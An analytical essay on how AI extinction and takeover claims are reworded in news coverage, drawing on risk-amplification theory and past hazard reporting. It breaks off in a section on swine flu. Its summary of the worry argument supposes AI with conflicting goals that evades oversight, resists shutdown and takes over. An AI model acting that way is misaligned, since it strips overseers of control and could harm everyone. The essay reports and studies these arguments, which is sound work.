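# How AI extinction claims change as they move through non-specialist media

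## What an AI extinction claim contains and the route it takes to the public

An AI extinction claim is a statement that artificial intelligence could or will cause the death of all humans. Computer scientists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have made such claims for years in papers, blog posts and interviews, usually with qualifications such as a probability, a time frame or a condition. Most people see these claims only in news stories or headlines, after several other people have reworded them.

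A catastrophe claim is broader than an extinction claim because it also covers very large harms from AI that stop short of extinction, such as many deaths or a permanent loss of human control over events. Reporters often treat the two as the same. Whether a story reports a claim accurately is also a separate question from whether the claim is true, since a reporter can repeat a false claim word for word.

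Insiders often give their view as one number, p(doom), which is a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published on the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) explained that people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also cover different periods. The views Scribner collected range from the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, and has also said that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Other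 popular figures come from surveys of researchers.

In the podcast interview behind TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, the researcher Paul Christiano gave both a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and something approaching "a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The 50% went into the headline. Inside a lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But hardly anyone would board a plane at those odds, and the public increasingly hears the number as a safety alarm.

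People who worry about extinction argue that because developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, nobody can be sure what goals a system has picked up. AI already does part of the work of AI research. Once it can do all of it, each generation could help to build a better successor, and AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it. Christiano (2026) made this argument in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* and guessed that full automation might take several months to several years. A system with goals that conflict with human ones might then evade oversight and resist shutdown. Scribner lists biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure among the ways it could do mass harm, and people could also use powerful AI to do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest version of the argument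 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reviewer in Lawfare noted that they find the disaster "horribly straightforward" and want to suspend all efforts to make machines think.

Some critics think the argument is poorly supported. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims with little support, speculative growth models and frequent descriptions of machines as though they had human inner lives. Other critics object to the claim's prominence, and someone could agree with them and still think the risk is real. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine feeds competition between nations, which suits technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

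### Seven elements to check

Two versions of a claim can be compared on seven elements: the speaker, the outcome, the probability, the time span, the conditions, the mechanism, and whose belief it is. A writer or editor can drop or change any of them, or add one the original lacked.

Christiano's Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, are a useful example. Wells (2026) quoted the opening at length in *Driverless*. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems with their own goals would be in control and people could no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development went as fast as possible, he put the odds at about 50%.

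The speaker is whoever made the claim, and the capacity in which they spoke matters as well as their name. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), on the technology news site The Next Web, covered a podcast that followed the lectures. Christiano stressed on the podcast that he spoke as a private citizen. The subheading includes that detail, but the headline identifies him only as an OpenAI board member. Other stories don't name the speaker ("experts warn") or attribute the claim to someone more famous.

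The person who states an extinction claim may not be the person who believes it. A speaker may be describing other people's fears, and one person's judgement can end up reported as fact or as the consensus of a field. Christiano's most quoted line began with "I think" and said that an AI accident was the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room, a hall in Toronto. In Newsweek, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the whole sentence in its opening. Its headline credits the warning to a board member but drops "I think" and replaces the people in the room with "you".

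The outcome moved further. Takeover with many deaths is a catastrophe claim. The line beneath the headline of Dellinger (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely…*, at Gizmodo, another technology site, describes AI that "could kill us all pretty soon", which is an extinction claim. Wells's own subtitle says AI will probably kill "most of us". An outcome can also shrink to "disruption".

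Wells's "probably" also changes the probability, because the most likely single cause of death can have a probability well below one half. Christiano's podcast figure changed less. He said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", a rough choice between two orders of magnitude, and the headline has "about 10%". Writers can also drop the number and leave only "could", or add a number to a claim that had none.

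Christiano gave his odds over three years, with some risk in the next six to twelve months. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, opened by putting the odds at a coin toss "over the next year or so", which applied the three-year odds to about one year.

Wilkins's opening sentence also drops the condition. Christiano's coin-flip odds applied to the fastest course of development, and he hoped for lower odds if governments stepped in. Wilkins opens by saying a coin flip may be "the best odds we get", though he quotes the condition two paragraphs later. Bareis and colleagues describe this pattern with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which someone says "if A, then B" and people go on to discuss B as though A had already happened. Some coverage keeps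 the condition. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), from the finance site EconoTimes, has an "if" in its headline and states that the 10% and the near-50% cover different periods.

The last part of the claim is the mechanism, the account of how AI would cause the outcome. It takes the longest to explain, so it is easy to cut, and film references often replace it. Wilkins, for example, likens Christiano to the engineer in *Terminator 2* who learns that his invention will destroy humanity.

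### The 22-word statement of May 2023

The best-known extinction claim is also one of the least detailed. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence with a long list of signatures. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". They included Hinton, Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman, a US congressman and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

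Under the seven checks, the statement identifies its speakers in a public list and explicitly names extinction as the outcome. It gives no probability, date, condition or mechanism. The signatories committed themselves to a view about priorities, so someone who thought extinction quite unlikely could have signed in good conscience.

The organisers left the gaps on purpose. Roose (2023), in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that they kept the statement brief to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or remedies. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told him that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". Meyer (2023), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quoted Hendrycks as saying that with anything longer, "people might object to small details". Meyer suspected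 that a sentence without proposals also appealed to company heads because it makes their technology sound powerful and leaves their options open. The claim was already simple before journalists reported it, and any probability or date in a later version was added by someone else.

The organisers also made the first alteration. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk of extinction as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement compares how much effort the world should put into each risk, while the headline compares the sizes of the risks. A smaller risk may deserve equal effort if hardly anyone is working on it. Roose also wrote of a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", and The Spokesman-Review made the comparison more bluntly in *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*. These writers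 may have taken the comparison from the press release or reached it on their own.

The speaker element changed the same day. The headline of German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentions only executives, although the article's first sentence also lists researchers and other public figures. Someone who read only the headline would think the statement came from the industry. By September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note.

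### From the source to the reader

A claim usually starts in a research paper, a post or an interview. A press office or social media users then pick out a line. A wire service, which sells stories to many newspapers at once, may condense it, and a specialist reporter may call the speaker and add context. Staff on rewrite desks then turn other outlets' stories into their own without fresh interviews, and aggregators collect and repost stories. Finally, software may reword the story, possibly without anyone at that step having read the original. Scholars of the social amplification of risk call each person or organisation along the way a station. Few claims pass through every station, and the order varies.

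A claim can be shortened at the first step on its route to the public. In the introduction to his podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) gave a 1 in 3 chance that, "absent any slowing down", AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. The episode's full title includes "We could be 12 months away" but omits the odds and the condition.

Stories about the Toronto lectures went through the later steps within a week. Gizmodo published on 12 November, and Wilkins credited it on 16 November for the line about the people in the room. 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026), a Ukrainian rewrite that credits Futurism, appeared the next day. The one-year deadline and the talk of death or enslavement stayed unchanged. Wilkins quotes Christiano as putting that outcome at "maybe 20 percent", but the figure is missing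 from both sites' main headlines. The Ukrainian article opens by tying the coin flip to the fastest path of development, a condition missing from Wilkins's opening. A later writer can therefore restore a condition that an earlier one left out, at least when the quotation has survived.

By contrast, the San Juan Daily Star reprinted Roose's 2023 story almost word for word, changing "on Tuesday" to "earlier this week". A reprint brings everything in the original to more readers, both the accurate parts and the phrase "on a par with".

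### Trade, finance and tabloid outlets

Outlets differ in what they need from a claim. In outline:

| | Trade | Finance | Tabloid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | People who work in one industry | Investors and managers | A mass audience |
| Income | Advertising, events, newsletters | Subscriptions, advertising, conferences | Advertising and copy sales, both dependent on audience size |
| Deadlines | Hours to days, often with a specialist on the story | Minutes for market news, a day or so for newsletters | Minutes to hours, with much rewriting |
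| Typical angle | What it means for companies and products | Who gains or loses money or power | Personal danger, a striking figure, a deadline |

The Next Web, for instance, runs its own conference and sells advertising. Meyer, writing in a Fortune newsletter on the business of technology, asked what a finance reader would ask, which was what Altman stood to gain by signing.

The types overlap in practice. Futurism covers technology, but Wilkins's story is short and mocking, with death in the headline, like a tabloid story. The types also do not predict accuracy in any simple way. In the Toronto case, a small finance site kept the condition, while a general news magazine put "you" in the headline. However, a handful of stories about one man cannot establish a pattern.

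### Four kinds of change

To see the differences, suppose a Dr Lind writes: "If governments leave the largest AI systems unregulated, I put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2060 at about 5%."

Simplification leaves out parts of a claim but keeps the rest faithful to the original. For example, "AI could wipe out humanity without regulation, researcher says" omits the original's number and date.

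Distortion gives readers something Lind never said: "AI will kill 5% of humanity by 2060, researcher says." A probability has become a death toll.

Sensationalism appeals to the emotions through wording, pictures or placement. In the headline "Terrified scientist's chilling warning: 1-in-20 chance AI wipes us ALL out by 2060 unless governments act," the newspaper kept all of Lind's figures but added the terror.

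Attenuation makes the claim weaker than it was: "Researcher calls for closer oversight of AI."

These categories can overlap. Removing only the "if" from Lind's claim looks like simplification, but it distorts the claim by turning a conditional 5% into an unconditional forecast. A headline can also be both sensational and distorted.

Softened claims are harder to spot, because a mild headline gives no one a reason to check it, and the softening can also begin at the source. In a comment on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one participant complained that cautious phrasing in a 2019 draft by Christiano had led journalists to think the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was fairly low. The same commenter pointed to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. The commenter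 estimated that more than 80% of specialists thought it was above 10%, but that estimate rests on private correspondence, so it is weak evidence of what specialists thought. The commenter also worried that readers given a range come away with the lowest number, a concern that does not depend on the estimate.

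## Social amplification of risk: the theory, its predictions and its critics

The idea that a claim passes through stations, each able to strengthen or weaken it, comes from the social amplification of risk framework (SARF). Kasperson, Renn and colleagues set it out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), with nuclear plants and toxic waste in mind. They wanted to explain why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor cause great alarm and heavy losses, while people pay little attention to others that do far more harm.

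They returned most often to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Even so, the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, and the whole industry faced stricter rules, less use of reactors worldwide and stronger public opposition. Their opposite examples were radon, a radioactive gas that collects inside houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt. Scientists know a great deal about the harm these do, but the public takes little interest. In SARF, the response to Three Mile Island is an example of amplification, and the calm about radon is an example of attenuation.

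Experts usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By that measure, the certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives are equal risks. Most people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how catastrophic it could be. Kasperson and colleagues thought some of these concerns were legitimate and that the technical definition left them out.

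### From hazard event to ripple effects

The sequence starts with a hazard event, such as an accident, the discovery of a polluted site or a report that people have been exposed to something harmful. The event produces signals, which are pieces of information about the risk. One message can carry several kinds of meaning. A notice about a factory might include its daily emissions of a pollutant (a fact), a conclusion that they threaten health (an inference), a remark that they exceed the legal limit (a value judgement) and a reference to "big business" (a symbol). Someone passing the notice on can change the message a good deal without altering the fact.

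The signals then reach the stations, which Kasperson and colleagues list as the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and a person's friends and colleagues. A station takes in only a fraction of the information that reaches it, interprets it, attaches values to it, and checks the interpretation against what its peers think. It can therefore alter a message both when interpreting it and when rewording it for others.

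A risk message can first change before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was anxious about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol also released the chemical into the air. From the start, politicians, reporters and the public heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

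People then put up with the hazard, avoid it, protest or demand new rules. These reactions have consequences, such as lost sales, falling house prices, higher insurance costs and distrust of officials, which other people notice and react to in turn. Kasperson and colleagues compared this to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

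Ripple effects can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and these are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

### What makes a signal stronger

Kasperson and colleagues name four properties of information that can raise public alarm: volume, dispute, dramatisation and symbolic wording. A high volume of coverage can raise alarm whether or not the stories are accurate, because repetition draws attention to one problem at the expense of others and makes past failures easier to remember. Adding reassuring stories may not help. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

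Disputes among experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and if they already fear it, their concern is likely to grow. An example of dramatisation is the news that spread during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and throw radioactive material into the air. Symbolic wording includes the "mushroom clouds" that many people associate with nuclear energy. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message. They also thought a prestigious source could make up for thin content, at least for a while, and gave a group of Nobel laureates as an example of a source that commands attention.

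Some events, called signal events, cause alarm far beyond their direct harm because of what people think they reveal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody is in control and worse is coming.

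A signal event need not involve physical damage. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of officials who resign "in 'conscience'", which people may take as proof that managers are hiding the danger. Reassurance can also backfire. If regulators say a contaminant in drinking water poses very little risk compared with other things, listeners may conclude that the regulators don't care who gets hurt.

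### The test on 128 hazard events

Four years later, members of the same group tested these ideas on 128 hazard events in the United States. In *The social amplification of risk*, Renn and colleagues (1992) compared each event's physical harm, the amount of press coverage, lay people's perception of the risk, the public response, and the eventual economic and political impact. They counted stories in Nexis, a news database, and relied on panels of experts and students for many of the other ratings.

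In the study, perceptions and reactions were more closely related to the number of people exposed to the hazard than to the size of the harm. Those reactions helped to determine the economic and political impact, which physical harm alone did not explain. Press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical consequences.

This supports SARF's main claim, that social reactions affect the consequences of a hazard. It is weaker evidence about how they do so. The panels rated the events after they were over, so panel members may have remembered which ones drew a strong reaction, and their ratings may partly reflect the coverage. A correlation across events also cannot show that news stories caused the reaction. Finally, all 128 events had already happened, so their deaths could be counted.

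*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* cites work by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food, in which perceived risk rose with a burst of media attention and seemed to fall back as the coverage faded. People's view of the food's benefits stayed less favourable for at least a year. Busby and Onggo (2012) report in *Managing the social amplification of risk* that empirical research has found misconduct by an organisation is typically the largest influence on amplification. This fits the idea of a signal event, because people can learn something about future accidents from misconduct, as well as about the one that has happened.

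### What the critics object to

Two critical replies appeared in the same issue of the journal as the original paper. Arie Rip, a sociologist of science, asked whether SARF described a miscalculation or made a value judgement. Steve Rayner, another social scientist, thought the amplification metaphor was muddled because it implies that a risk signal exists outside society, which then distorts it. A 2019 essay from the James Hutton Institute, *It was like the Titanic*, restated the problem. To show that a risk gets too much attention, an analyst needs to know how much would be right, and SARF has no scale for that, so a count of tweets about the Zika virus can't by itself show that there were too many.

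The original paper denies that there is any "true" risk for society to distort, but in practice it uses experts' assessments as the baseline, since its opening puzzle depends on hazards that are minor "as assessed by technical experts". That works tolerably for radon and Three Mile Island, where specialists broadly agree, but badly where they don't. Busby and Onggo add that it encourages officials to correct the public when the experts may be wrong.

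The essay's other criticism is that SARF mixes two meanings of amplification. The word can mean that people talk about a risk more, or that the risk causes more harm. One can happen without the other. Residents of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, were in danger before the fire there in 2017, though few people were talking about the danger.

Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, replied by pointing to researchers who drop the idea of a correct risk level. Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, proposed that amplification is an accusation groups make against one another to explain why others react differently. They based this on interviews and focus groups with farmers, vets, officials, virologists, journalists, retired people and mothers of young children about outbreaks of animal diseases such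 as bird flu. The participants defended their own views and found reasons why everyone else was exaggerating the risk or playing it down. Busby and Onggo had expected lay people to correct their first impressions against expert statements and found no sign of it. Some participants thought the media had sensationalised bird flu, while virologists in particular thought reporters had underplayed it out of scientific ignorance.

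Busby and Onggo then built a computer simulation with two actors, a public and a risk manager, each of whom adjusted for the distortion it expected from the other. Opinions drifted much further apart than in a version without that mutual suspicion. In the more complex versions, the anxiety and the drop in economic activity persisted after the simulated outbreak ended. The model is deliberately crude and treats the whole public as one actor, so it shows what suspicion could do but not how often it does so.

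Critics have also called SARF untestable. It labels too much alarm "amplification" and too little "attenuation", so it can describe any outcome after the fact. In their 2022 restatement, Kasperson and colleagues mostly concede this, calling SARF "a conceptual framework and not a theory" that is useful for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. They cite a study of the US opioid crisis in which SARF helped to explain why the public response stayed muted until 2011 but gave no way to judge whether any response was appropriate. This is a reasonable defence of SARF as a checklist, but they also list why and how some risks are amplified as a remaining question, and they had set out to answer that question in 1988.

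The least developed part of the framework is its account of power, interests and audiences. It calls newspapers, ministries and companies "stations", a term that suggests equipment and obscures their interests. The opioid study found that SARF gives too little weight to economic incentives. *After amplification*, a 2003 chapter by three British researchers, challenged the framework's account of the media's role. HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, rejected the picture of a public that passively receives expert knowledge. People combined what they read with personal experience and other sources.

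Social media platforms have their own interest in amplification, since they profit from posts that provoke outrage, and an engineer's ranking rule may decide which posts people see. Kasperson and colleagues wondered in 2022 whether amplification of that kind is really social. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European review from 2021, cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that wider spread of a message online need not produce greater amplification.

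Calling a risk "amplified" is a political move, as the Hutton essay points out. It discredits the people who are worried. Saying that a risk is being overlooked lends them credibility, and each side of the argument over AI extinction uses the description that suits it.

### Availability cascades

SARF describes what stations do to a message, but a claim can also gain force even if its wording stays the same. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A claim that people hear often comes to mind easily and seems more plausible, so more of them repeat it, and others hear it more often still. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

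People join a cascade for two reasons. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. This is rational, since someone without the time to study toxic waste has good reason to follow people who seem to know. In a reputational cascade, people speak as if they agree because they want approval or fear censure, whatever they privately think. The two usually reinforce each other. A cascade can stay within a region, a profession or a core of activists.

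Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They may work in government, the media, business or charities, and their motives may be selfish or generous. The article's main examples are American scares that Kuran and Sunstein consider costly errors, such as the one over Alar, a chemical used on apples. They wanted institutions that would shield civil servants from sudden public pressure, and a scientific database that would make people less dependent on popular perceptions.

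A cascade can also spread a true warning. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy and starting debate about long-neglected problems. The loop depends on how many people seem to believe a claim, so it works the same way whether the danger is real or imaginary. A claim's rapid spread is therefore poor evidence either for or against it.

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk shows how the two accounts differ. Its long list of signatures gives readers a reason to believe the claim, because the signatories should know, and gives later speakers some cover, because a Nobel laureate has already said it. A newspaper could start a cascade by reprinting the statement exactly. The claim would seem more plausible with each copy, but a check for altered wording would find nothing. SARF can account for this effect because it emphasizes volume, so the cascade model is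 better seen as a more detailed account of one part of the process than as a rival to SARF.

Kuran and Sunstein also need a baseline against which to call a belief "mistaken". Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticised Sunstein's approach to risk on different grounds in *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that decisions about regulating risk also endorse one contested vision of society over another, which expert cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Paul Slovic had co-written the original SARF paper. If he and his colleagues are right, people who disagree about a technology may be disagreeing about how to live, and better data would settle only part of the argument.

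### A hazard that has never happened

SARF's sequence starts with a hazardous event, but AI has never caused human extinction. Coverage starts instead with an interview, an open letter, a book or a resignation. Kasperson and colleagues did allow for signal events of this sort. But when an official resigned from a nuclear agency, reporters could look up how often reactors had failed and what had happened. For claims about AI extinction, they can look up only other people's arguments and perhaps smaller incidents whose relevance is disputed.

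Expert estimates of AI doom can't serve as a baseline either, because they range from near certainty to very low odds. For a disaster that would kill about eight billion people, a 1 in 10,000 chance means 800,000 expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. A story that reports only Hinton's estimate exaggerates the danger if LeCun is right and understates it if Yampolskiy is, and no measurement can currently settle the question.

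Hindsight often settles arguments about whether a danger received too much or too little attention. After the Grenfell fire, people broadly agreed that the danger had received too little. Extinction would leave nobody to reach that agreement, and ten safe years would prove little, because extinction would probably not happen in that time even if the risk were 10%. A serious accident short of extinction could shift opinion, though people would still argue about how much it implied.

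The seven-element check still works, since it compares a version of a claim only with its source. But a reporter can pass this check by reproducing an extreme estimate perfectly and still mislead readers about what most researchers think, so the choice of speaker also needs checking against the spread of expert opinion. Busby and Duckett's approach adds a comparison between groups. If AI researchers complain that the press exaggerates the risk of extinction while campaigners complain that it plays the risk down, that disagreement is itself a finding, whoever is right.

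### What SARF predicts about extinction claims

SARF allows a risk to grow or shrink, so predicting only that "the media will distort the claim" would not test the framework. A useful prediction specifies the direction of the change and the evidence that would count against it.

If the theory is right, insiders who break ranks should get more coverage than outsiders who make the same claim and give it the same probability. A resignation in protest suggests that managers are hiding something, which an outside academic's paper doesn't do even if its argument is better. The prediction is wrong if coverage instead depends on new evidence or the size of the stated risk. Famous speakers such as Nobel laureates attract reporters whether or not they work at an AI company, so a fair test needs to compare insiders and outsiders of similar standing.

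As a claim moves from station to station, its conditions, time span and mechanism should disappear sooner than its outcome and the speaker's title, because stations filter information and prestigious names and dramatic outcomes catch attention. The assumption that headline writers prefer drama to caveats comes from what is known about their incentives, not from SARF itself. It implies that outlets whose revenue depends on audience size should drop conditions, time spans and mechanisms more often. The prediction is wrong if writers drop all seven elements at about the same rate, or restore conditions as often as they drop them.

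Some stations should weaken the claim through ridicule or euphemism. Ridicule adds a symbol, such as a killer robot or the word "doomer", that marks the speaker as unserious. Euphemism removes a symbol, for example by changing "everyone dies" to "disruption" or "societal risk". Both should be most common where the writer or the audience has a stake in the technology, and common too in the quiet periods between signal events. A study of systemic risks that Kasperson and colleagues summarised in 2022 found that people tend to underrate dangers that feel distant and ambiguous and whose scientific assessment they distrust. AI extinction fits that description closely. If softened versions are rare, or no more common in trade and finance outlets than in tabloids, that would count against the idea. Researchers counting such cases need to be careful with film references, because a picture of the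 Terminator may frighten one reader and make another laugh, and only tests on readers can show which effect is stronger.

The last prediction is that readers' worry about AI should rise and fall with the number of stories, as it apparently did with genetically modified food, and that quoting a sceptical expert should do little to lower it, because dispute adds to the fear that nobody understands the hazard. Busby and Onggo's work suggests instead that readers discount whichever expert they already distrust, so their views move further apart while the average level of worry barely changes. An experiment could test both accounts by adding a sceptic to some copies of a story, then measuring the average level of worry and how much it varies between readers. If the sceptic simply made readers less worried, that would be evidence against both.

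## How the press reported earlier hazards

Researchers have studied newspaper coverage of dangers since the 1970s, mostly by content analysis. This means sorting a defined sample of texts by written rules and counting the results, so that others can check the count. The researchers' findings on disease, accidents, climate and asteroids offer a comparison for coverage of AI.

People who complain that the press exaggerated a danger may mean exaggeration by volume, in which newspapers print too many stories about it, even if every story is correct. They may also mean exaggeration by content, in which stories overstate the danger by inflating the odds or the harm, or by leaving out facts that put them in proportion. Researchers usually rate tone separately.

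To show that the press ran too many stories about a hazard, researchers need a baseline, which SARF lacks. They usually use the number of deaths.

### Causes of death

In 1979, Barbara Combs and the psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known comparison of how much newspapers cover different causes of death and how many people die from them. They counted stories in two American local newspapers, one near each coast. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Charting Death*, they reported about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. In the same passage, disease deaths are almost 1,000 times homicide deaths, which is probably a copying error. The United States had about 20,000 homicides a year at the time and fewer than two million deaths from all causes, so the ratio was nearer 100, which is still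 a very large mismatch with the coverage.

Readers have a similar bias. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Newspaper coverage may cause this bias, though editors and readers may simply share an interest in dramatic deaths.

The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of American deaths with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. According to *What do we die of?* (2025), a summary of the figures in the Catalan newspaper Ara, terrorism causes less than 0.001% of deaths but took up 18% of the New York Times's coverage of death. Heart disease causes 29% of deaths and got 4.1% of that coverage. Homicide causes less than 1% of deaths and took up 52%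 of Fox News's coverage of death.

Someone who ranked dangers by how often they appear in the news would get the order badly wrong. But these counts can't show that a particular story was wrong. Death tolls are also a debatable standard for news, since heart disease kills roughly the same number of people every year and a terrorist attack raises questions about policing and politics that a heart attack doesn't.

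Singer and Endreny (1994), in *Reporting on Risk*, studied the volume and accuracy of hazard coverage. They monitored 15 American newspapers, magazines and television programmes for four months in 1984, and some of them for four weeks in 1960. They found 3,828 stories about hazards and coded 1,275 in detail. The number of stories about a hazard was essentially unrelated to the number of people it killed. The media favoured accidents that kill five or more people at once. They reported harms, such as the number of dead, but seldom the probability of harm.

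Coverage also understated some dangers. During the 1984 monitoring period, many stories covered the space shuttle, but none mentioned any risk. Two years later, Challenger exploded. In SARF's terms, omitting the risk was attenuation, and a researcher who sampled only frightening stories would have missed it.

Singer and Endreny tested accuracy by comparing each story that cited a published piece of research with the original. In two-fifths of the stories, at least one statement differed substantially from the research report. NBC News, for example, said that researchers had studied 133 men who suffered massive heart attacks while exercising, when only nine of the 133 had done so. Stories with a named author contained more omissions and alterations than anonymous ones. Wire service stories had the fewest substantially different statements, which is mildly encouraging because more outlets print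 wire copy. The comparison leaves out the many hazard stories that have no traceable source.

### Coverage of hazard events

Other evidence suggests that the press has a better sense of proportion. Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996), in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, reused the 128 hazard events from the SARF test to study what determined how much coverage each event received. Only objective facts, such as the number of casualties or the amount of damage, had a significant effect, while how emotive the event was did not.

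The researchers then considered whether the emotion might come from headlines, photographs and loaded words, which a count of stories would miss. They compared bare factual summaries of the events with the full stories and headlines. On balance the full stories were less emotional than the summaries, even for nuclear and toxic accidents. The researchers' best-supported explanation was that reporters let officials put the facts in perspective, which made the authorities seem to act more responsibly than the facts alone would suggest. In *Media underplay technology hazards*, a magazine report on the study, William Freudenburg said that reporters may be "underplaying the dangers inherent to a technological world".

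Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argued in *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies* (1994) that the amount of coverage an environmental risk receives has nothing to do with how serious it is for health. He also thought that alarming content is more common than reassuring content, except perhaps in a crisis, when journalists may hold back to avoid causing panic.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each side compares, and both findings can be true. Freudenburg and colleagues compared events that had already happened, and a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more coverage than one that kills two. Singer and Endreny compared whole categories of hazard. Heart disease gets little coverage for the number of people it kills because its victims die one at a time, so there is seldom an event to report. When a danger has not yet produced an event, the number of casualties can't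 guide coverage.

### Germany's "climate catastrophe"

Climate change was a danger of this kind in the 1980s, when most of the harm lay in the future and the evidence consisted of projections. In *Risks of communication*, Weingart, Engels and Pansegrau (2000) studied how German scientists, politicians and journalists talked about it between 1975 and 1995. They used discourse analysis, which follows how groups define a problem over time and relies less on counting than content analysis does.

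The press took the phrase "climate catastrophe" from scientists. In 1986 a working group of the German Physical Society publicly warned of an impending "Klimakatastrophe". That summer the news magazine Der Spiegel put the word on its cover with a picture of Cologne Cathedral standing in the sea, which made the catastrophe look like a single event.

Weingart and colleagues concluded that scientists, politicians and journalists each changed the claim in their own way. Scientists made it political by calling for action. Politicians reduced complicated and uncertain research to targets for cutting carbon dioxide. Journalists ignored the uncertainty and described a series of events that would lead to disaster without immediate action. Rhomberg builds on this work in *Risk perceptions and public debates on climate change* and argues that science, politics and the media each follow their own rules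 and priorities. On that view, a claim would change as it passed between them even if everyone were honest.

A later study of German coverage, *Legitimizing climate policy*, was much more favourable to the press. It analysed about 1,200 media stories and found that they closely matched the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The two studies used different methods and material, so they don't directly contradict each other. One plausible reason for the difference is that, after governments set up the IPCC in 1988, reporters could check a dramatic quotation against an agreed summary of the research. They had no such summary when the physicists gave their warning.

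### Swine flu

The 2009 influenza pandemic, commonly called swine flu, is a good test case because officials warned of mass death that did not occur. That summer the chief medical officer for England gave a worst case in which 30% of the British population caught the virus and 65,000 people died, and a best case of 3,100 deaths. Fewer than 500 people died in the UK, and many commentators then accused the press of hype.

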